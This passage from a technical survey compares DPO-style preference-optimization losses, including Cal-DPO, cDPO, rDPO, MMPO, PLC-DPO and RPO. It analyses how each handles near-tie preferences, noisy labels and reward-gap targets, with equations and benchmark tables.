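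With real reward scores, Cal-DPO's targets reflect the strength of each preference. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the two responses in a 60–40 pair have centered rewards of about 0.2 and −0.2, which give targets of +2 and −2. Even an exactly tied pair labeled once would end at a log-ratio margin of only 0.4, because the squared terms outweigh the pairwise term. Cal-DPO therefore addresses weak preference signals only when a developer supplies scores that measure them.

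The developer would have to center those scores for each prompt and rescale them so that a gap of 1 means 73% agreement. If an AI judge gives two responses 8 and 7 out of 10, using the scores directly at β = 0.1 sets the targets at +80 and +70, so training tries to make both responses vastly more likely. Fitting the difference between the two scores, which a later section covers, removes the need for centering. Xiao and colleagues used the ±½ defaults in their experiments, even though UltraFeedback comes with GPT-4 scores.

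### Results in the original experiments

On standard benchmarks, Cal-DPO's largest gains over DPO were in following explicit instructions (IFEval) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). The table shows accuracy for Zephyr-7B after training on UltraFeedback. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which falls to zero for a pair once its margin is large enough. CPO combines a pairwise loss with a term that makes the chosen response more likely.

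| | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.21 | 28.13 | 2.04 | 58.28 |
| DPO | 10.49 | 21.76 | 1.36 | 61.26 |
| IPO | 11.52 | 27.14 | 1.25 | 60.84 |
| SLiC | 12.45 | 33.74 | 1.38 | 55.38 |
| CPO | 13.32 | 33.06 | 2.15 | 57.00 |
| Cal-DPO | 21.72 | 34.87 | 2.42 | 63.23 |

DPO lowered the model's GSM8K score, while Cal-DPO raised it. But SLiC and CPO did almost as well as Cal-DPO. Cal-DPO's lead over SLiC is smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.3 points for a score near 35% on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Its lead on IFEval is much larger, at 8.4 points over the best alternative.

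This comparison leaves out the two closest methods, DPO with an added likelihood term and DPO-Positive, which penalizes a chosen response that falls below its reference probability. Xiao and colleagues included both when they trained Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the starting model's and with the dataset's chosen responses, which gave the following win rates:

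| | TL;DR, against start | TL;DR, against chosen | Dialogue, against start | Dialogue, against chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.22% | 57.58% | 69.32% | 59.35% |
| DPO with likelihood term | 69.37% | 55.26% | 65.34% | 55.28% |
| DPO-Positive | 72.95% | 58.82% | 68.77% | 57.91% |
| CPO | 73.13% | 58.89% | 72.30% | 63.39% |
| Cal-DPO | 75.61% | 59.37% | 73.52% | 64.61% |

Cal-DPO came first in every column, though it led CPO by only 0.5 to 2.5 points. Adding the squared terms to IPO and SLiC also improved their results on the dialogue data.

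The choice of β makes it doubtful that calibration explains these gains. Xiao and colleagues searched values from 0.001 to 0.1, found that smaller ones usually worked better, and report using 0.001 in their experiments. At that value, the default targets are +500 and −500. A response with a log-probability of −250 can rise by at most 250, so it cannot reach the +500 target.

With targets this distant, the slope of each squared term is almost constant. For the chosen response, it shrinks only from 1,000 to 960 as the log-ratio rises from 0 to 20. Xiao and colleagues used the RMSprop optimizer, which, like AdamW, adjusts for the gradient's size, so these large slopes don't necessarily cause large steps. But training then stops when the run ends rather than when the implicit rewards reach the right values. Even a near tie has a target margin of 1,000, so the finite target no longer protects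 it. The results are better evidence for raising the chosen response's probability directly than for matching rewards to a scale.

### Other ways to control absolute likelihood

Adding a likelihood term to DPO is the simplest alternative:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta h) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x).$$

The second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, with strength λ. It puts the same weight on the chosen response's log-probability however well the model already ranks the pair. This makes sense when the chosen response is a correct solution, but if both responses are poor, the term trains the model to imitate the better of the two. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on summaries and dialogue, this method did worse than plain DPO.

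DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. As Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, describe it, the method puts the penalty inside the logistic function. With a strength λ, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h-\lambda\max(0,-\ell_c)\,]\big).$$

In the worked example, the penalty is zero at step A. At step B, it reduces the margin of 11 by 5λ. Step A therefore has the lower loss if λ is above 1.2, and step B is worse than the start if λ is above 2.2. For any λ, a large enough fall in the rejected response's log-probability can still offset a fall in the chosen response's.

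C2-DPO, Asadi and colleagues' own method, ties the two responses together. They trace the joint fall to a KL penalty that in effect covers only the responses in the data. One version of their remedy asks the two log-ratios to add up to zero:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta h) + \lambda\,(\ell_c+\ell_r)^2.$$

If the rejected response's log-ratio falls by 2, the chosen one's should rise by 2. The penalty does not set the size of the margin, so DPO's best margin for a pair with many labels stays the same. Asadi and colleagues used a weak penalty, with λ = 0.0002. In the worked example at β = 0.1, step B still has a lower loss than step A, and λ would have to exceed about 0.0004 to reverse the order.

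This version also conflicts with the rule that probabilities add up to one. When a prompt has only two possible responses of equal probability, their log-ratios can add up to zero only if the model does not change. A second version keeps the sum of the two responses' probabilities fixed, so the chosen response can gain at most the probability the rejected one had. The version with log-ratios did better in head-to-head tests against DPO, with a Claude model as the judge.

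Anchored preference optimization (APO), which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives each response its own loss term. In the version that *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) lists, one term falls as the chosen response's log-ratio rises, and the other falls as the rejected response's log-ratio falls. The pressure to raise the chosen response's log-ratio therefore doesn't weaken just because the rejected response has become unlikely.

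However, APO's separate terms have a drawback for weak pairs. When 60% of labels favor one response and 40% favor the other, the opposing terms cancel except for a net 20% in favor of the majority. That remainder keeps widening the margin between the responses, so no finite margin is optimal, even with unlimited labels.

Self-play preference optimization (SPPO), from Wu and colleagues in 2024, has a loss that Asadi and colleagues describe as Cal-DPO without the DPO term. With fixed labels, it consists of the two squared terms alone:

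$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\ell_c-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(\ell_r+\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Cal-DPO and SPPO should behave almost identically at the same β, because the pairwise term has little influence in Cal-DPO. Xiao and colleagues did not use SPPO as a baseline, so their experiments don't show whether the pairwise term adds anything.

The next table compares the methods on a 60–40 pair at β = 0.1, where the correct log-ratio margin is 4.1. It gives the margin that minimizes each loss if the model can set each log-ratio freely, even where that would require a probability above 1. The single label favors the majority's choice.

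| | Many labels | One label |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.1 | infinite |
| DPO-Positive | 4.1 | infinite |
| C2-DPO, log-ratio version | 4.1 | infinite |
| APO | infinite | infinite |
| SPPO, fixed targets | 2.0 | 10 |
| Cal-DPO, default targets | 1.7 | 10 |
| Cal-DPO, true rewards | 3.7 | 4.1 |

Only Cal-DPO with true rewards comes close in both columns. DPO-Positive and C2-DPO can keep the chosen response likely without changing what happens when the model memorizes a single label.

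### Later comparisons

Asadi and colleagues tested several of these methods on the same starting model and dataset that Xiao and colleagues used. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, C2-DPO, their own method, scored higher than DPO, Cal-DPO, SPPO and DPO-Positive. They also observed that raising the chosen response's probability does not always produce the best model, and that the best results usually came with higher probabilities for some responses outside the data. This fits the $Z(x)$ calculation, in which a chosen response should lose probability if much better responses exist.

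In the most independent test, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with 20 variants of DPO, including Cal-DPO, DPO-Positive, APO and SPPO, using the same code and data and five random seeds for each. DPO averaged 49.76% on GSM8K, and none of the others beat it by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons.

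Li's significance test was strict enough to miss moderate gains. Even the 4.1-point difference for ORPO, the highest-scoring variant at 53.89%, was not significant. Cal-DPO could therefore have a real advantage of a few points, but Li found nothing close to the 13-point gain over DPO that Xiao and colleagues reported on the same benchmark.

The two setups differ in ways that could explain this. Li trained on the model's own answers to GSM8K problems, and DPO raised accuracy well above the starting model's 31.16%. Xiao and colleagues trained on general chat data, where DPO reduced GSM8K accuracy, so a method that avoided this drop could show a larger advantage over DPO. Li also used β = 0.1, which sets Cal-DPO's targets at ±5 instead of ±500. Model size may matter too. SimPO, the variant of DPO without a reference model, ranked last among Li's offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters and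 first at 7 billion. Xiao and colleagues also found their largest gains at 7 billion.

*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) discusses Cal-DPO but compares its own method only with tuned DPO and SimPO. In those experiments, DPO consistently beat SimPO, contrary to the results published by SimPO's developers.

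## Soft labels and corrections for wrong labels

Cal-DPO limits margins by adding a target for each response. Changing the label is a simpler way to get a finite target. If training treats the "chosen" label as 90% likely to be right, the loss starts to rise once the margin is large enough. With only one label per pair, however, it is hard to tell how much to trust each label.

### One error rate for the whole dataset

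Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, assumes that a fraction ε of labels is wrong. It is ordinary label smoothing applied to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta h) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta h).$$

This has the same form as the average loss over many judges, with 1−ε in the place of the majority's share, so its minimum is at

$$\beta h = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

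With ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest at an implicit margin of 2.20, which is a log-ratio margin of 22 at β = 0.1. If the margin grows past this point, the gradient reduces it, even when the model has memorized the pair.

A single ε gives every pair the same target margin. For a 60–40 pair, a target of 2.20 is more than five times the correct margin of 0.405. Setting ε to 0.4 would fix that pair, but it would also hold a 95–5 pair to 0.405 when its correct margin is 2.94.

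Smoothing also counts errors twice when the model can average over many labels. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) point out in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* that errors already shift plain DPO's best margin by pulling $q$, the observed share of labels for the first response, towards one half. cDPO pulls the share further, to $q+\varepsilon(1-2q)$.

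Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, corrects for the errors instead. If the error rate is known, a developer can subtract the expected contribution of the wrong labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta h) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta h)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over random reversals at rate ε, this equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. It is unbiased in that sense, but its slope on a single label is

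$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}}{dh} = -\beta\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-\beta h)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(\beta h)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Every term in the fraction is positive, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Its slope approaches $-\beta\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ rather than zero, so the loss has no lower bound. The table gives the slopes for one label at β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1.

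| Log-ratio margin, $h$ | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.050 | −0.040 | −0.063 |
| 22 | −0.010 | 0.000 | −0.022 |
| 46 | −0.001 | +0.009 | −0.013 |

At a margin of 46, rDPO pushes a memorized pair apart about 13 times as hard as DPO does. So removing the bias doesn't limit overfitting, and the constant push can make it worse. The next table shows the best implicit margins if errors actually reverse 10% of labels.

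| | Correct margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 pair, many labels | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 95–5 pair, many labels | 2.94 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 2.94 |
| Either pair, one label | | infinite | 2.20 | infinite |

rDPO is right when labels are plentiful, and cDPO is the only one of the three with a finite answer when they are not. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, confirmed the first half of this in simulations of a simple linear preference model. With 10% of labels reversed at random, the relative error in the estimated parameters was 0.44 for cDPO, 0.36 for DPO and 0.22 for rDPO.

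### A soft label for each pair

One error rate can't distinguish a near tie from a clear win, but a judge's scores might. Margin matching preference optimization (MMPO), which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2024, turns the score gap $\Delta s$ into a target probability $t=\sigma(\gamma\,\Delta s)$, where γ converts the judge's units to the Bradley–Terry scale. The loss is cDPO's with $t$ in the place of 1−ε, so the best implicit margin is simply

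$$\beta h = \gamma\,\Delta s.$$

Equal scores give a target of zero, and larger gaps give proportionally larger targets. If γ is right and the scores reflect the judges' preferences, the margin stops growing at the correct value even for a pair the model has memorized. Kim and colleagues reported that MMPO overfitted less than DPO and that, as of June 2024, their 7-billion-parameter model outscored others of its size on RewardBench, a test of how well models rank responses.

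Furuta and colleagues, also in 2024, used soft labels differently. They replaced the probability of each response in the loss with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, using weights of $t$ and $1-t$. After taking logarithms, the new margin is

$$\big[t\,\ell_c+(1-t)\,\ell_r\big]-\big[t\,\ell_r+(1-t)\,\ell_c\big] = (2t-1)\,h,$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(2t-1)h\big)$. Geometric averaging is therefore DPO with a separate β for each pair, equal to the usual β times $2t-1$. An exact tie has no effect on training. For a 60–40 pair at β = 0.1, the starting slope is −0.010 instead of DPO's −0.050.

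Unlike MMPO, geometric averaging sets no finite target for the margin, so the loss on a 60–40 pair keeps falling as the margin grows. Beyond a log-ratio margin of about 25, the loss has a steeper slope than DPO's. Like SP²DPO's low β, and for the same reason, geometric averaging protects near ties only if training stops early.

Furuta and colleagues accept this because they doubt that matching preference probabilities is the right goal. A model that accurately predicts a 60–40 split doesn't necessarily write better responses, and the soft-label loss shifts some probability back to the weaker response. They found the largest gains on data where most labels indicated only moderate confidence.

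### When the judge's scores are wrong

Soft labels depend on the size of the judge's numbers as well as their order. Suppose a judge is overconfident and reports three times the correct log-odds for every pair:

| True share preferring the first response | Share the judge reports | MMPO's best implicit margin (correct value) | Geometric averaging's multiplier on β (correct value) |
|---|---|---|---|
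| 60% | 77% | 1.22 (0.41) | 0.54 (0.20) |
| 95% | 99.99% | 8.83 (2.94) | 1.00 (0.90) |

All of MMPO's targets triple. Under geometric averaging, the clear win's weight barely changes because its multiplier cannot exceed 1, but the near tie gets almost three times its proper starting weight.

A developer can easily correct an error shared by every pair by collecting several human labels for a small sample of pairs and choosing the γ that best predicts them. Lowering β increases MMPO's target log-ratio margin, $\gamma\,\Delta s/\beta$, just as raising γ does, so ordinary tuning of β may also correct some of the error.

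Errors that differ between pairs are harder to correct. The Skywork reward model that Zhang and colleagues tested gave the higher-scoring response an average probability of 0.76 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. Used as a soft label, 0.76 sets an implicit margin of 1.15 where zero would be correct, and lowering γ enough to fix this would also shrink the margins of clear wins. A judge that favors long responses is worse, because its soft labels teach the model to prefer longer responses by a definite amount. Coarse scores cause the opposite error when a judge gives both responses 8 out of 10 although most people prefer one of them. MMPO then trains the model to have no preference between them, whereas a binary label might have taught the real preference.

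### Finding the wrong labels during training

Other methods need no scores. They look for labels that the model in training contradicts, and differ in what they assume about those labels.

Dr. DPO (Wu et al., 2024) guards against a worst case in which the training data differ from the clean distribution. In practice, its loss gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. When its extra temperature is set to 1, a pair's weight is proportional to $\sigma(\beta h)$, so Dr. DPO in effect treats a label to which the model gives a low probability as probably wrong. Qu, Li and Yuan multiplied the DPO loss by $\sigma(\beta h)$ directly and got win rates within 3.3 percentage points of Dr. DPO's in all six settings they tried. ROPO assumes that labels are reversed at random at a constant rate. It alternates between training with a noise-tolerant loss and filtering out suspicious pairs, but it never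 reverses a label.

PLC-DPO goes further and can train on the opposite label. Cho and colleagues first standardize each pair's implicit margin $m=\beta h$ by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. The result, $z$, sets three weights that add up to one:

$$q_{\text{clean}}\propto \pi_{\text{clean}}\,e^{z/\tau},\qquad q_{\text{flip}}\propto \pi_{\text{flip}}\,e^{-z/\tau},\qquad q_{\text{tie}}\propto \pi_{\text{tie}}\,e^{-|z|/\tau'}.$$

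The constants π are starting weights, and τ and τ′ set how quickly the weights respond to $z$. The clean weight multiplies the DPO loss, the flip weight multiplies the DPO loss with the label reversed, and the tie weight multiplies $\log(1+e^{|m|})$, which is lowest at a margin of zero. Training begins as plain DPO, and the corrected loss later counts for more on pairs where one of the three weights is clearly the largest.

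When the margin is positive, the tie loss equals the reversed-label loss. For such a pair, PLC-DPO is therefore a soft-label method in which the flip and tie weights together serve as ε, and the target changes with $z$ during training.

The tie weight has little influence. If the three starting weights are equal and both τ and τ′ are 1, it is never the largest of the three. A pair one standard deviation above the running mean gets weights of 0.79 for clean and 0.11 each for flip and tie. For a pair one standard deviation below the mean, the clean and flip weights are swapped. At the mean, all three weights are one third, and the method reduces to plain DPO.

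Subtracting the mean creates a further problem for near ties. Once most margins are positive, a pair with a small positive margin has a negative $z$, so PLC-DPO shifts weight towards "reversed" even though the model ranks the pair as labelled. This may explain why the flip weight identified equal-score pairs slightly better than the tie weight did. Consistent with this, removing the flip state hurt performance more than removing the tie state. The average win rate over DPO on four test sets was 59.0% for the full method, 57.6% without the tie state and 51.6% without the flip state.

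Reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), Luo and colleagues' method, gives each label a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the observed label as

$$w\,\sigma(\beta h)+(1-w)\,\sigma(-\beta h).$$

The method is equivalent to DPO at $w=1$, treats the label as uninformative at $w=½$, and reverses it at $w=0$. A penalty keeps $w$ at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label strongly enough. The method scales margins by their spread but doesn't subtract the mean, so a small positive margin never counts against a label. It assumes that most labels are right and that an initial round of DPO has already moved the model in the right direction.

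### Experiments with randomly reversed labels

To test their method, Cho and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 5% to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the altered data. They then used a reward model to compare each trained model's answers with those of a DPO model trained on the unaltered labels. The table gives win rates on the Vicuna questions.

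| Labels reversed | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 53.1% | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| ROPO | 58.8% | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |

PLC-DPO led at every rate, but Vicuna has only 80 questions, so each figure has a standard error of about 5 points. PLC-DPO also had almost its whole advantage before anyone reversed a label. (Cho and colleagues' table includes a method called rDPO as well, but they credit it to a paper on length regularization, so it may not be the debiased loss.)

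A second test gives better evidence that the correction responds to noise. On Nectar, a dataset with cleaner labels, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PLC-DPO won 50.0% of comparisons with DPO when both used the original labels. With 30% of labels reversed for both methods, it won 72.3%. ROPO's win rate against DPO rose from 25.9% to 69.3%, so it handled the noise nearly as well but performed much worse than DPO on the original labels.

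Luo and colleagues reran PLC-DPO with its developers' code and measured which pairs it corrected. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs (passes through the data), with three random seeds, and gave cDPO and rDPO the true error rate. Win rates are against DPO trained on unaltered labels, over 2,000 prompts. The last column shows how often each model's ranking of held-out pairs matched the unaltered labels.

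| Labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Ranking accuracy at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | 65.3% |
| cDPO | | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% | 66.9% |
| rDPO | | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 61.2% |

PLC-DPO's win rate didn't fall, yet its corrections were no better than random. With 30% of labels reversed, 30% of its correction fell on the reversed pairs. RW-DPO targeted them better, with 51% of its correction on those pairs, but it flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, and half of the labels it flagged were correct. The two methods had nearly the same average win rate.

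So finding wrong labels can't be the main reason for PLC-DPO's result here. The models may instead have been undertrained. After one epoch, DPO on unaltered labels won only 37.8% of comparisons against its own two-epoch version, so moving further from the starting model helped. PLC-DPO reached 48.5% after one epoch with no reversed labels. Luo and colleagues note that giving contradicted pairs less weight enlarges the margins in the next fit, which could have the same effect as more training. Neither team reports a comparison with DPO tuned to move equally far from the starting model.

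The accuracy results support Furuta and colleagues' doubts about matching preferences. cDPO ranked held-out pairs most accurately but produced the worst responses, and the two methods with the highest win rates ranked pairs least accurately. cDPO is a reasonable choice for a developer who wants a well-calibrated implicit reward, but not for one who only wants good answers.

Qu, Li and Yuan also found that cDPO performed worse than DPO. They trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data with 20% to 40% of labels reversed, and used GPT-5.1 to compare 800 responses from each model with DPO's. The table gives wins minus losses in percentage points. Their own method, PACMR-DPO, uses a small network to weight each pair. They train that network so that the model's preference stays the same when the prompt is translated into Chinese and back.

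| | Summaries, 20% | 30% | 40% | Dialogue, 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | −21.9 | −24.4 | −14.8 | −20.8 | −20.9 | −9.3 |
| IPO | −41.5 | −28.5 | −13.1 | −33.6 | −23.3 | −11.4 |
| rDPO | +32.9 | +41.4 | +41.1 | +25.3 | +32.5 | +22.1 |
| Dr. DPO | +44.4 | +51.8 | +36.5 | +40.1 | +44.0 | +23.6 |
| PACMR-DPO | +47.6 | +52.6 | +49.5 | +44.9 | +60.8 | +24.0 |

cDPO and IPO, the two methods with finite targets for a single label, lost in every column. One epoch gives a model little chance to memorize labels, so a finite target has little to protect against, and smoothing still weakens the signal that the model gets from the average of many labels. PACMR-DPO's weights separated reversed labels from the rest on summaries at 20% noise, with averages of 0.33 and 0.72. On dialogue at 40%, the averages were 0.50 and 0.52, and its lead almost disappeared.

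### Errors that follow a pattern

Random reversals are easier to handle than a consistent bias because they cancel out over many pairs. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data with labels reversed either at random or by length, in favor of shorter responses. The table shows how often each model ranked test pairs correctly.

| | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
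|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Dr. DPO, random | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| GAPO, random | 66.8% | 65.6% | 64.9% | 62.8% | 59.8% |
| DPO, by length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr. DPO, by length | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 44.9% |
| GAPO, by length | 66.8% | 63.3% | 58.3% | 56.6% | 52.0% |

Dr. DPO beat DPO at every rate of random noise and at 10% length-based noise. At 20% and above, length-based noise pushed it below both DPO and the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably because "shorter is better" is an easy rule to learn. Once the model has learned it, the reversed pairs have low loss and the correct pairs that contradict the rule have high loss, so Dr. DPO gives those correct pairs less weight.

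Cho, Kim and Kim's own method, GAPO (geometric anchor preference optimization), judges a pair by how far its margin falls when the model's parameters are shifted, rather than by the size of the margin. At each step, it temporarily shifts the parameters in the direction that most reduces the batch's average margin, then gives smaller updates to pairs whose margins fall further. When 20% of labels were randomly reversed, the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights contained 30.1% reversed labels by the end of the first epoch, against 16.9% in the fifth with the highest weights. The weights therefore only slightly favoured correct labels, and most of the pairs that GAPO suppressed were correctly labelled.

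The length results may also come from how GAPO scores responses. It uses the average log-probability per token, as SimPO does, while DPO and Dr. DPO use the total, which depends more on length. The comparison doesn't include SimPO, so it can't separate the effect of GAPO's weights from that of the length correction. DPO's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 54.3% as the noise increased from 10% to 20%, which suggests that chance differences between runs are large. GAPO doesn't limit a memorized pair's margin, because its update shrinks but never changes direction.

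### What random reversals can show about near ties

Randomly flipping labels barely changes the expected vote on a near tie, so most of the harm in these experiments comes from clear wins that now have the wrong label. A method that does well in them can tolerate such labels, which is useful when annotators click the wrong button or a program swaps two columns.

It hasn't shown that it can find errors on near ties, and Luo and colleagues prove that no method could do so reliably from one label. Suppose the true implicit margin $d$ is known exactly and a label is equally likely to be intact or reversed. The best possible test of which it is still fails with probability

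$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

The error rate is 40% for a 60–40 pair, barely better than guessing, and 5% for a 95–5 pair. Identifying every reversed label in a dataset of $n$ pairs requires a margin of about $\log n$ on each pair. For 20,000 pairs, that margin is about 10, which means fewer than one judge in 20,000 would disagree with the majority.

Random reversals also preserve the order of preferences, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with random errors, all methods found nearly the same direction of preference but differed in the size of the margins, which win rates don't measure.

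Cho and colleagues came closer to testing near ties when they replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose scores were equal. PLC-DPO's average win rate over DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% at 30%. The win rate of RE-PO, which estimates only whether a label is correct or reversed, rose from 46.8% to 51.6%. Ties therefore seem to hurt DPO more than PLC-DPO. But equal scores from an AI judge may hide a real preference, and the test again measured win rates. To check whether a method gives near ties the right margins, researchers would need pairs with many human labels each. They could train on one label per pair and compare the resulting implicit margins with the log-odds of the full vote.

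## Training on the size of the reward gap

When preference pairs come with scores, a developer can put the reward gap into the loss, either as an offset that the implicit margin should exceed or as a target that it should match. Both methods separate the responses in a clear win more than those in a near tie, but only a target stops the near tie's margin from growing.

### A required margin

DPO with an offset (ODPO), which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed in 2024, subtracts a number $m$ from the implicit margin:

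$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta h - m).$$

The offset $m$ increases with the reward gap between the two responses. SimPO's target margin enters its loss in the same way but is constant across pairs.

For a single label, this is the DPO loss shifted to the right by $m/\beta$. The loss still falls as the margin grows, so the best margin is still infinite. The offset only makes the updates fade at a larger margin. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the offset equals the true reward gap, and training stops once the slope has shrunk to 0.01. DPO would leave every pair with a log-ratio margin of 22. ODPO would leave a 60–40 pair at 26 and a 95–5 pair at 51, where the correct values are 4 and 29. The difference between the two ODPO margins is correct, but both margins are 22 too large.

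Many labels per pair make the best margin finite, but they don't make it correct. If the offset counts as negative for labels that contradict the scores, the average loss is lowest at

$$\beta h = \mathrm{logit}(p) + m.$$

An offset equal to the true reward gap doubles the margin, because the labels already reflect the strength of the preference and the offset adds it again.

### A target margin

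NVIDIA's developers introduced reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) in their 2024 report on Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters. Their concern was that DPO keeps widening the margin even when the rejected response is only slightly worse, so the model can unlearn good responses. RPO turns the score difference $\Delta s$ into a target probability $t=\sigma(\eta\,\Delta s)$, where η converts the units, and penalises the divergence between $t$ and the model's prediction $q=\sigma(\beta h)$:

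$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = t\log\frac{t}{q} + (1-t)\log\frac{1-t}{1-q}.$$

Apart from a constant, this is the soft-label loss that MMPO uses, so its minimum is at $\beta h=\eta\,\Delta s$.

Reward distillation, from *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, uses a squared difference instead. If $g$ is the gap between the rewards that a separate reward model gives the two responses, the loss is

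$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}} = (g-\beta h)^2.$$

Once the reward model has scored both responses, neither loss depends on the binary label, because swapping the responses reverses the signs of both $g$ and $h$ and leaves the loss unchanged. A developer can therefore train on pairs that nobody has labelled, but if the reward model ranks a pair wrongly, a correct label can't counteract the error.

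### A small gap and a large gap

The table compares the slopes of the three losses for a 60–40 pair, with a reward gap of 0.41, and a 95–5 pair, with a gap of 2.94. It assumes β = 0.1 and correct scores. A negative slope means training widens the margin.

| Log-ratio margin, $h$ | Offset, 60–40 | Offset, 95–5 | Distillation, 60–40 | Distillation, 95–5 | RPO, 60–40 | RPO, 95–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
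| 0 | −0.060 | −0.095 | −0.081 | −0.589 | −0.010 | −0.045 |
| 4.1 | −0.050 | −0.093 | 0 | −0.508 | 0 | −0.035 |
| 29.4 | −0.007 | −0.050 | +0.508 | 0 | +0.035 | 0 |
| 46 | −0.001 | −0.016 | +0.839 | +0.331 | +0.039 | +0.004 |

The loss with an offset keeps falling as the margin grows. Its slope is still half its maximum steepness at the correct margin and flattens beyond that. The offset therefore sets a minimum margin but no maximum, whereas distillation and RPO also penalise a margin that is too large.

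Distillation and RPO also start with a weaker update on the near tie, by a factor of 7 for distillation and 4.5 for RPO. An exact tie gets no update at the start, and later updates only undo any separation that other pairs have caused. MADPO and SP²DPO don't provide this combination of a weaker first update and a smaller final margin. Distillation and RPO differ mainly in how they handle large errors. Distillation's slope grows in proportion to the error, so one badly scored pair can dominate a batch, while RPO's slope cannot exceed β.

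### Why the scores need converting

A judge's scores and Bradley–Terry rewards are on different scales. Suppose 60% of people prefer a response that GPT-4 rates one point higher than another, and each further point adds the same amount to the log-odds. One point then equals 0.41 units of reward. A five-point difference should give an implicit margin of 2.0, which means 88% of people prefer the higher-rated response. Using the raw difference sets the margin at 5, which implies 99.3%. At β = 0.1, this raises the target log-ratio margin from 20 to 50.

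With an offset, the same mistake keeps the update strong for too long. At a log-ratio margin of 40, twice the correct value, a raw offset of 5 still gives a slope of −0.073, steeper than DPO's at the start of training.

For distillation, as for MMPO, tuning β can fix the error. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* tested values of β from 0.01 to 100, a range wide enough to correct a large mismatch. Tuning β can't correct an offset, because β only rescales $h$ and the offset stays too large relative to the logistic function. The developer therefore has to fit the scores to a sample of human labels first, as described for soft labels.

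### Offsets from the model's own margin

γ-PO avoids the judge's scale by not using a judge's scores in the loss. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, derive each pair's offset from the implicit margin of the model in training. For each batch they choose the offsets that minimise the average loss, with a penalty that keeps them from becoming too unequal. Lowering an offset reduces the loss most on pairs with small or negative implicit margins, so those pairs get the smallest offsets.

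Sun and colleagues regard pairs with small implicit margins as ambiguous. If they are instead clear wins that the model hasn't learned yet, γ-PO weakens the update on the pairs the model could learn the most from.

The γ-PO paper also argues that its method amounts to label smoothing with a different error rate ε for each pair. Its theorem chooses ε so that the two losses have the same value, but only smoothing gives the margin a finite target. The approximation also requires the change in the offset to be much smaller than the implicit margin, which rules out pairs with margins near zero. When the model ranks a pair correctly and γ-PO lowers its offset, the formula gives a negative ε, which sharpens the label instead of softening it.

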